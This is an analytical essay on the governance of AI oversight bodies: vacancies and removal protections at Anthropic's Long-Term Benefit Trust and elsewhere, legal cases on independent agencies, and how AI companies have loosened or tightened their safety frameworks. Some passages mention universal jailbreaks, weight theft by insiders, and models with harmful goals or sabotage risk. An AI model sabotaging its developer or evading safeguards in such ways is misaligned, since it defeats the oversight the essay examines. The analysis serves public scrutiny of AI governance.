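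A board can also delegate work before it loses its quorum. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between American employers and unions, had no quorum for most of 2025. According to the law firm Proskauer, the board regained its quorum in December and soon authorized its regional directors to process charges and hold union elections if it lost its quorum again. Delegation keeps routine work going, but it also makes vacancies easier to tolerate.

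Outsiders can sometimes force an appointment. In Washington state, two seats on the five-member commission that enforces campaign spending rules had been empty for months when an activist filed a petition on 1 April 2026 to remove the governor from office. The governor filled one seat on 16 April and the other a week later, according to The Spokesman-Review's *With vacancies filled, WA campaign watchdog returns to full strength*. His first appointee came from a law firm that represents him, so the petition got the seat filled but didn't guarantee an independent member.

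### Anthropic's Trust, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can have vacancies at two levels: among its five trustees and among the company directors they elect.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who helped design the Trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. Counted from the May 2023 investment round, when Anthropic created the Trust's special shares, the deadline was about May 2027. Neither account gives dates for the steps in between, so some figures in the last column of the table are minimums.

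| Date | Trustees in office, out of five | Directors the Trust had elected | Directors it was entitled to elect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 5 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| May 2024 | 3 | 1 | At least 1 |
| June 2025 | 4 | 2 | At least 2 |
| January 2026 | 3 | 2 | At least 2 |
| Later in 2026 | At least 3 | 4 of 7 | A majority |

Two of the founding trustees left the Trust, Jason Matheny in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024. The Trust then had three members until June 2025, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. According to Anthropic (2026), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined in January 2026 as two more founding trustees left, leaving the Trust with three members again.

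The Trust elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, to Anthropic's board in May 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. According to Anthropic, Trust-elected directors became a majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. The board then had seven members. Two were Anthropic founders and one came from an investor, so the fourth Trust-elected director must be Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

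One reading of this record is that the Trust was not using all of its power to elect directors. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quoted an Anthropic spokesperson in December 2023 as saying that the Trust elected "presently one of five seats", but the Trust's first director did not join until the following May. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reported that Anthropic's valuation then rose from $61.5 billion to $350 billion during 2025. The company may well have passed its fundraising milestones by then, while the Trust still had only two directors on the board.

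The delay could have mattered, because the board approves changes to Anthropic's safety framework. When the company lengthened the interval between tests in October 2024, the Trust had appointed only one director.

The empty seats may instead reflect careful selection. Anthropic spent a year searching for its first trustees, and said it used the time before the Trust's first election to improve the legal structure and consider candidates. It also intended the gradual transfer of power to leave room for correcting mistakes. People who understand AI, have no financial stake in Anthropic and are willing to serve must be hard to find, and the majority was in place before the deadline.

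Both readings fit what Anthropic has announced. Knowing when the Trust gained each right and began each search would help to decide between them, because a seat that stayed empty for a year during an active search is much less worrying than one that nobody tried to fill.

Because the trustees pick their successors, outsiders cannot leave the Trust's seats empty the way presidents and the Senate have left seats empty at the FEC. But outsiders may also find it hard to make the trustees fill a seat. Morley and colleagues name the company and certain groups of its stockholders as the parties who can enforce the trust agreement, and both might benefit from a weak Trust.

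Vacancies will still matter after Anthropic sells shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that, according to the company's prospectus, directors elected by the Trust hold a majority of the board's authorised seats. If the Trust left enough of those seats empty, directors chosen by others could outnumber its own. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so one departure would leave it with a single member.

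### Safety teams inside companies

A safety team inside a company usually has no fixed number of seats and no quorum. Managers can shrink it, leave it without a head or dissolve it, and they may not have to tell anyone outside.

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

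OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. That can be a good reason to close a team, since safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may learn of problems sooner than a separate group would.

The computing pledge was hard to check even while the team existed. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that became a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more. OpenAI set no public schedule, so it could have provided very little for three years and still said it planned to keep the promise in the fourth. Once the team was gone, no group in the company had an obvious claim to the remainder.

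OpenAI has closed other teams since. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left at the same time to do policy research independently. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, made the team's head its chief futurist and described the change as routine reorganisation.

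A vacant leadership post can be easier to fill. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who leads the testing of models for dangerous abilities, and it announced an appointment in February 2026.

An outsider would need to know how many people still do a closed team's work, and how much computing power they have, to find out whether that work continues elsewhere. Companies rarely publish either figure. The FEC's decline is much easier to follow because the agency publishes its caseload and must tell a court when it lacks a quorum. It did so in its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), after a political group sued it for failing to act on a complaint.

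## Term limits, staggered terms and protection from removal

A fully staffed oversight body can still be weak if the company or government it oversees can get rid of members who cause trouble. Rules on how members join, how long they stay and how they leave each make one way of controlling the body harder, but each also has a drawback.

| Seat rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
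| Fixed terms | Members serving only for as long as they please the appointing party | A poor member may stay until her term ends |
| Term limits | Members growing too close to the people they oversee | The body loses its most experienced people |
| Staggered terms | One appointer replacing everyone at once | Reformers need years to fix a body that has gone wrong |
| Automatic filling of vacancies | The appointing party disabling the body by delay | Whoever controls the fallback choice gains power |
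| Several appointers | One party choosing a majority | Appointers may send loyalists, who then deadlock |
| Ban on financial interest | Members profiting from the decisions they judge | Fewer qualified people are willing to serve |
| Removal only for cause | Dismissal over an unwelcome vote | Removing an incompetent member may take a lawsuit |

Staggered terms depend on other rules to work. Suppose a five-member board has five-year terms, one of which ends each year. A chief executive who fills every vacancy needs three years to choose a majority. If he can also dismiss members at will, he can replace a majority in a day. If he can't dismiss anyone but can enlarge the board to eleven seats, he can appoint six new members who outvote the original five. A charter that staggers terms therefore also needs to fix the number of seats and the grounds for removal.

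Filling empty seats automatically requires a second appointer who can act if the company doesn't. For example, a charter might let the remaining members fill any seat that the company has left empty for 90 days. The company would then gain nothing by waiting, but the members could pick people like themselves.

Splitting the appointments among several groups can prevent any one of them from choosing a majority. If the company chose two of five members and its employees, a university and a regulator chose one each, the company would still need to win over only one other member to get a majority.

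Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust relies heavily on its ban on trustees having a financial interest in the company. A trustee who held shares could lose a lot of money by favouring a delay, but the ban also means that trustees get no reward for doing the job well.

### Short renewable terms and long single terms

A member with a short renewable term must regularly seek reappointment, and she may vote with that in mind. A long single term removes this pressure. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve one eight-year term, so no government can offer them a second one as a reward.

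But with a single eight-year term, a bad appointment lasts eight years. Members' expertise can also go out of date, which matters more for AI than for most subjects. Someone who began an eight-year term in 2018 would have taken office two years before OpenAI announced GPT-3. Members serving a single term also still need a job afterwards, possibly in the industry they oversee.

Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, serve one-year terms. Short terms can make members reluctant to upset whoever decides whether they are reappointed. That concern is weaker here because the trustees choose their own colleagues, so a trustee does not need the vote of Anthropic's management to stay.

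A trustee needs her colleagues' votes to be reappointed. If a simple majority decides, three trustees out of five can drop the other two within a year, and when the Trust had only three members, two could drop the third. Annual terms let the Trust correct a poor choice quickly, but they also give the majority power over any dissenter. Self-selection adds another risk, because trustees who had gradually come to share the company's views would probably choose successors who agreed with them, and nobody outside the Trust could appoint someone different.

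The Trust's record doesn't show how much this matters. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson joined at its founding in 2023, and Anthropic announced in January 2026 that they had "concluded their terms". With one-year terms, that implies each was renewed at least twice. Two other founding trustees left for reasons unrelated to any vote. Jason Matheny wanted to avoid conflicts with his work at the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano took a government job. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a trustee chose to leave or the other trustees declined to renew her term.

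A compromise would be a single term of about five years, with one of the five trustees' terms ending each year. No trustee would depend on anyone for reappointment, and a poorly chosen trustee would serve for about five years at most.

### Staggered terms

If a body has n seats with evenly staggered terms of T years, one seat opens every T/n years. Someone who fills every vacancy and needs m seats for a majority must wait about m × T/n years. The Federal Reserve Board, which governs America's central bank, has seven members with staggered 14-year terms, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). A seat opens every two years, so a president who relied on expiring terms would need about eight years to appoint a majority of four. In practice many governors resign early, which shortens the wait.

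Anthropic plans to stagger its board of directors once most of its seven co-founders are gone and their special share no longer exists. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to KSL. Under Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. These include elections for the directors whom the Trust does not choose, according to NDTV Profit.

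The plan would replace one defence against a takeover with another. A seven-member board might be divided into groups of two, two and three, with one group elected each year. A buyer who won every seat up for election would hold at most three seats after the first annual meeting and would have to wait another year for a majority. Such a buyer couldn't get a majority as long as the Trust elects most of the directors, so staggering would matter most if the Trust had also lost its powers.

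Staggered boards deter hostile buyers. Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000 in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002). They estimated that an effective staggered board raised the average target's chance of remaining independent from 34% to 61%. Delaware law adds to this protection because, by default, shareholders can remove the directors on a staggered board only for cause.

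Staggered terms also delay the replacement of a board that has drifted from its mission. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly moved to electing every director annually this century, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders. Staggered terms would do little to protect Anthropic's Trust-elected directors from the Trust, which can remove them.

### Evidence from central banks

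Central banks offer the best test of whether protecting officials from removal changes results. A government that has promised low inflation is often tempted to break the promise before an election, the time-inconsistency problem Kydland and Prescott described. Many governments have responded by giving control of interest rates to officials they can't easily dismiss.

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They scored each country's central-bank law from 0 to 1 on sixteen points. These covered the governor's appointment, term and dismissal; who made policy; the bank's objectives; and limits on lending to the government. A governor's term of more than eight years scored 1, for example, and a term of four years scored 0.25.

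They also counted how often governors actually changed. Iceland averaged 0.03 changes a year, while Argentina averaged 0.93, or a new governor about every 13 months.

To stop a few hyperinflations from dominating the results, they converted each inflation rate π into

D = π/(1 + π).

Inflation of 10% gives a D of about 0.09, while inflation of 1,000% gives about 0.91.

Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation. Among developing countries, legal independence made no clear difference, but those that changed central bank governors more often had higher inflation. One plausible reason is that some governments ignored the law and pushed governors out. Low turnover did not prove independence either, since a governor can keep his job for decades by doing as he is told. Cukierman and colleagues therefore treated turnover as a warning sign mainly when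 it exceeded roughly 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year, which means an average stay of less than four or five years.

Later researchers found both measures less reliable. Jakob de Haan and Willem Kooi studied data from the 1980s on up to 82 developing countries and found that turnover was related to inflation only when they included countries with very high inflation (*Does Central Bank Independence Really Matter?*, 2000). Using data on 137 countries from 1970 to 2004, Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and de Haan then showed that part of this relationship exists because high inflation makes a governor more likely to lose his post (*Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, 2008). Once they allowed for this, turnover no longer predicted average inflation.

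Evidence on whether central banks' legal independence lowers inflation is also mixed. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron's *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?* (1997) found that it did not help explain inflation after accounting for differences such as openness to trade and public debt. Jeroen Klomp and de Haan pooled 59 studies in 2010 and concluded that journals had favoured positive findings, but that there was still a genuine link between legal independence and lower inflation. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) found this link even in a study of 118 developing countries, with a stronger effect in the more democratic ones.

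Daron Acemoglu and colleagues offered an explanation for the mixed record in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008). Making central banks more independent reduced inflation most in countries with moderate checks on politicians. The reform added little where checks were already strong, and politicians could get around it where checks were weak.

Neither the law nor turnover predicts results well alone. The law matters where something else makes the government obey it. Turnover can be a sign that a government is ignoring the law, but it may also result from other problems. The same caution applies to Anthropic's Trust. Four of its five founding members left between September 2023 and January 2026, a rate of about 0.34 departures per seat per year. That rate would be a warning sign at a central bank, but the reasons given for two of the four departures were unrelated to pressure from the company.

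### Removal only for cause after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For ninety years, Congress could protect members of many American agencies by allowing the president to dismiss them only for cause, which usually meant "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 she lost by six votes to three.

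In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts argued that because the Constitution grants "the executive Power" to one president, officials who use that power must answer to him, and that they can do so only if he can dismiss them at will. The FTC uses executive power because it writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal on the theory that the agency's work was mostly legislative and judicial.

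Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that no clause of the Constitution mentions removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. The same day, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". Trump had tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Cook kept her seat because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond.

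Dozens of other agencies have clauses like the FTC's, and most are now unlikely to survive a challenge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or officials whom agency heads appoint. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects lawyers to argue that the president may also dismiss some of those officials and ordinary civil servants.

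The president could therefore probably fire members of a federal AI regulator that wrote rules and punished companies without cause, however long their terms. Congress might still be able to protect members of a purely advisory AI board from removal, because the Court did not rule on bodies without executive power, but such a board couldn't require companies to do anything.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also act indirectly, by requiring Senate confirmation, a quorum, or a supermajority large enough that the president's party needs at least one vote from the other side. These requirements constrain a president who wants an agency to act, but not one who wants it to do nothing, as the Federal Election Commission's long paralysis illustrates.

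*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal agencies, so companies can still promise their own safety staff protection from dismissal. Caputo (2024) proposed this in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*. At the time, OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of its Safety Advisory Group, who rotated every year and had no protection from removal. The board relied on the group, and on the Preparedness Team that reported to it, for information about dangerous models. Caputo concluded that the chief executive controlled the people the board depended on to check him.

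Caputo recommended that the board ratify appointments, that the company restrict removals, and that it set aside money for the safety staff so that their funding did not depend on the company's continued growth. He took the last idea from the Federal Reserve, which funds itself with interest on securities instead of relying on Congress each year. Caputo accepted that protected staff would slow decisions. He thought this trade-off more worthwhile in a company than in a government, because a company's profit motive works against the public good. He also doubted that any internal structure would be enough without outside regulation.

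### Ben & Jerry's and the nine-year limit

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had protected board seats for much longer than any AI company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement set up an independent board whose directors chose their own successors. The board could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and integrity.

For about twenty years, Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent directors settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response. In 2022 Unilever bypassed the independent directors and arranged for the licensee to keep selling there permanently. The directors sued, and the two sides settled that year.

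Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors returned to court in 2024, accusing Unilever of censoring statements about the war in Gaza. They later accused it of suppressing criticism of Trump and ousting a chief executive who supported the brand's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. About a week later, Ben & Jerry's adopted a nine-year limit for directors, along with other governance changes. FoodBev's *Ben & Jerry's to remove three board members following implementation of term limits* (2025) explains that directors stood for re-election every year, and anyone who had served more than nine years would be ineligible in 2026.

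The limit applied to three people, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. She had said that same month that she would not resign under pressure, and had been on the board since 2007, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025). She left immediately, and the other two were due to leave at the end of the year. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January, and that the remaining two both had links to Magnum and Unilever.

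The company said the limit followed Magnum's rules and good corporate practice. This is plausible, since Britain's Corporate Governance Code lists more than nine years' service among the circumstances likely to impair a director's independence, and Mittal had served eighteen. The limit may not have been the main reason for her departure. RetailDetail's *Magnum ousts Ben & Jerry's chair* (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Magnum had found her unsuitable after an investigation into conflicts of interest at the brand's charitable foundation.

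Still, the limit helped empty a board whose job was to resist the owner. The company adopted it during a lawsuit between the directors and the company's owners, and it counted years the directors had already served. If it had counted only service after its adoption, Mittal could have stayed until December 2034. A charter can guard against this by applying new eligibility rules only to future service, or by requiring the protected directors to consent to them.

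Magnum also stopped funding the foundation, though it says it remains committed to doing so. The foundation won permission in March 2026 to join the lawsuit. In August, Ben & Jerry's appointed three new independent directors with backgrounds in civil rights and social justice, after what it called a thorough selection process (Ben & Jerry's, 2026). It also indicated that it would replace the foundation entirely. Ben Cohen, a co-founder of the brand, argues that the company added the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement.

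On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he held that the merger agreement did not give the independent directors or the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over who joins or leaves the board. The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility requirements, which seem to include the nine-year limit. Two claims about missed payments also survive in full.

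Mittal is separately suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported that Magnum accused her in September of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct as chair.

An AI company that wants its overseers' seats to be secure would need to put in writing who can enforce that protection. The independent directors had strong powers on paper, but when their seats were threatened, most of their claims failed because the agreement had not given the directors the right to bring them.

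### The case against mission guardians

The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, draw a different lesson from the same history. They use the term "mission guardians" for people, such as the Ben & Jerry's directors, who can put a company's stated mission ahead of its investors' returns. They accept critics' usual worry that guardians can give in to commercial pressure, but argue that guardians may also do too much, because they neither answer to investors nor gain personally from a good decision.

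In this account, the Ben & Jerry's directors harmed both sides. Unilever lost billions in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was ever worth, and Unilever's chief executive resigned. The directors had wanted to stop certain sales but instead made them permanent.

Fried and Reiter give a similar account of the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, which they think was partly about safety. Several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors, and Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. They add that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk, because the nonprofit still controls the for-profit company's board and can block its decisions on safety.

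They expect Anthropic to avoid such a crisis, mainly because a supermajority of its stockholders can end the Trust. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026), they concede that this "kill switch" may also make the trustees less effective at pursuing safety.

The argument rests on two failures among the three companies that Fried and Reiter identify as having such guardians, but one could equally conclude from both that the guardians had too little power. The sales in the West Bank became permanent because Unilever could bypass the directors, and OpenAI's board could not enforce its dismissal of Altman.

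The financial losses are also hard to attribute to the dispute over Ben & Jerry's sales in Israel. Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 after investors learned of its unrelated, failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. A full assessment of the Ben & Jerry's arrangement would have to include the two decades it lasted before its public crisis.

Some investors even think Ben & Jerry's independent directors protected their money. Before Magnum's first annual meeting in May 2026, seventeen funds asked the company how it would secure the board's independence. One argued that the social mission was the source of the brand's value, according to RetailDetail's *Les militants et les investisseurs se font entendre lors de l'assemblée générale*. But together the funds reported holding only about $1.3 million of Magnum's shares, too little to show what most of its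 investors think.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect because the stakes differ. Investors bear most of the loss if an ice cream company's directors overreach, but people who never bought a share could be harmed if an AI company's guardians hold back from stopping a dangerous model. Fried and Reiter's evidence gives good reason to doubt that guardians can win an open fight with investors and staff, but it doesn't show that an AI company would be safer without them.

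## How companies have rewritten their own safety frameworks

Protecting overseers from removal does little good if the company can change the rules they apply. AI companies have often rewritten their safety frameworks since 2024. They have moved thresholds, turned duties into options or goals, and made some promises depend on what their rivals do. They have also added some new duties.

### How an amendment becomes policy

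Anthropic's amendments are the easiest to follow. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer formally propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, but other staff do much of the drafting. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Anthropic released it in February 2026, in the same week as a dispute with the Pentagon, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year.

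The public is the last to learn of changes. In the May 2025 version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". It announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the day that version took effect, so outsiders had a few hours' notice at most. The July 2026 version requires Anthropic only to publish a change by the day it takes effect. Neither the May 2025 version nor the July 2026 version requires a public comment period.

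Anthropic logs the changes to its safety framework and the reasons for them, but many companies make revisions harder to judge. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They warn that without a log and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

The log also shows how a breach can lead to an amendment. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic admitted to four lapses. It finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. It replaced the specified tests of model autonomy without first amending the policy, though one reading of the text required an amendment. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed to show that models were a safe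 distance below the threshold.

Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk. It responded to three of them by changing or clarifying the policy, which included extending the deadline to six months. It responded to the weak testing techniques by tracking the gaps. A three-day delay is trivial, but if a company relaxes a rule each time it breaks one, its compliance record will look good no matter how much its practices slip.

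### Thresholds that moved

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. Until then, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, with or without links to a foreign state, which it defined as people who have persistent access to the systems that process the weights or who "can request time-limited access". The main text still listed employees among the threats covered, but a footnote excluded the employees best placed to steal a model.

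Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time. Under the new wording, the company could meet its own standard without a strong defence against an engineer who requested access to the weights and copied them.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of novices using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that they were more likely to get access through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. Karnofsky adds that staff had disagreed about whether the standard required protection against skilled employees with authorised access, and he thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time available.

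The argument about novices is reasonable but incomplete, because a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give every novice an unguarded model. The timing also counts against Anthropic, since its reasoning would have been just as sound months earlier, when the company was not close to having to meet the standard.

In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in two ways, one making it easier to cross and the other harder. Under the February 2026 version, a model would cross the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors" make weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The May version requires only the potential for damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" involved, so that a well-funded team could do without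 one of the few hundred leading specialists. A model that saved such a team years of work without replacing the specialist might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. Anthropic says the new wording follows the actual threat more closely.

It has had even more trouble defining when AI has automated AI research.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| May 2025, lower level | A model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
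| May 2025, upper level | AI progress in one year matched two years at the average rate of 2018 to early 2024 |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one; no lower level |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubled for reasons that plausibly included automated research |

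The doubling test depends heavily on the baseline rate of progress. Anthropic measures progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, doubling the rate of progress means growth by a factor of g² in one year. In Anthropic's example, g is 9, so the threshold is growth by a factor of 81. If g were 12, the threshold would be 144. Since July 2026, the baseline has had to be at least the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without much help from AI, so a faster sustained period of such progress in the past raises the threshold.

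Anthropic also clarified in July that the doubling test is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI has made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. If a chip shortage halved the rate of progress and AI's contribution doubled it again, the overall rate would stay the same and the test would not be met. When the shortage ended, progress could speed up sharply before the company had taken the measures the threshold was supposed to trigger. Anthropic replies that if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, there is good reason to expect the existing trend to continue, and that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement.

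Anthropic probably avoided little work by dropping the lower level, although the timing looks suspicious at first. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level, but admitted that ruling the level out was becoming hard without more subjective judgements than it would like. Version 3.0 dropped the level two weeks later. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have needed only ASL-3 security, which it had already introduced, and a written case that it was controlling the risks from models with harmful goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

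Google DeepMind made a similar threshold vaguer. In its February 2025 framework, one threshold for AI research applied when AI progress was "substantially accelerating", and the company gave "2x" as an example. It later removed the figure. Google could now decide that a model which doubled the pace of AI progress had not accelerated it substantially, or that a smaller increase was enough, and an outsider would find either decision harder to dispute.

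### The end of Anthropic's unilateral pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company wrote that "we will pause training" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not ready. If it couldn't protect a finished model even with temporary measures, it promised to withdraw the model from use or delete its weights.

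Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still describes strong safeguards for the most dangerous models, but mostly as industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Pausing, which used to be required, is now optional in most circumstances. In the current version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has not promised to.

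Anthropic also turned other duties into goals. Under the old policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress needed at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing it. The new policy makes comparable security a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central records of important development work and search those records for threats. It lists targets like these in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which it will grade itself.

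Anthropic says it will try not to lower goals merely because it has missed them. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two goals: launching the security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are useful, but neither shows that a model has become harder to steal.

Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can replace its research staff, cannot protect it from foreign spies, and knows that a careless rival has a similar model. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training until its security was good enough, unless it first lowered the security requirement. It may now continue if it publishes a report explaining why the benefits justify the risks. It also needs approval from the board and the Trust if the rival's model is a major part of that justification.

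### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can match their safeguards.

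Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is arguably when an extra dangerous model is most likely. Anthropic acknowledges that these commitments are limited and that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply.

The old pledge also had an exception. A footnote in the May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the American government to act. The old pledge applied unless Anthropic invoked this exception, whereas now the company has to delay only in either of two unusual situations.

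OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

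These conditions rule out simply copying the least careful company, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If a rival released a model that could help novices make biological weapons, OpenAI could release a similar model with weaker filters than its framework would otherwise require, arguing that anyone who wanted such help could already get it. OpenAI is rewriting the framework and may change the exception.

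Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against competitors could weaken their standards together. Suppose three companies keep their safeguards at level 10, and a newcomer releases a model at level 4. Each of the three could drop to level 5 and still be more careful than the newcomer. If the newcomer then drops to level 2, the three can drop to level 3. Each step adds little risk compared with what is already on the market, but by the end the three companies have abandoned most of their protections. A fixed minimum would prevent this, but it would sometimes hold back a careful company when doing so achieves little.

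### Deleted pledges and new duties

In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles, removing a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google's executives argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments on national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law, but building a system that selects targets for a weapon would no longer break a specific promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

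Some revisions have made frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover manipulation, models with harmful goals and models it uses only internally. Meta added provisions on losing control of AI and explained in more detail how it identifies risks. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking.

xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute found that xAI's framework has no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models, so the company could release a model that exceeded a threshold without breaking its own rules.

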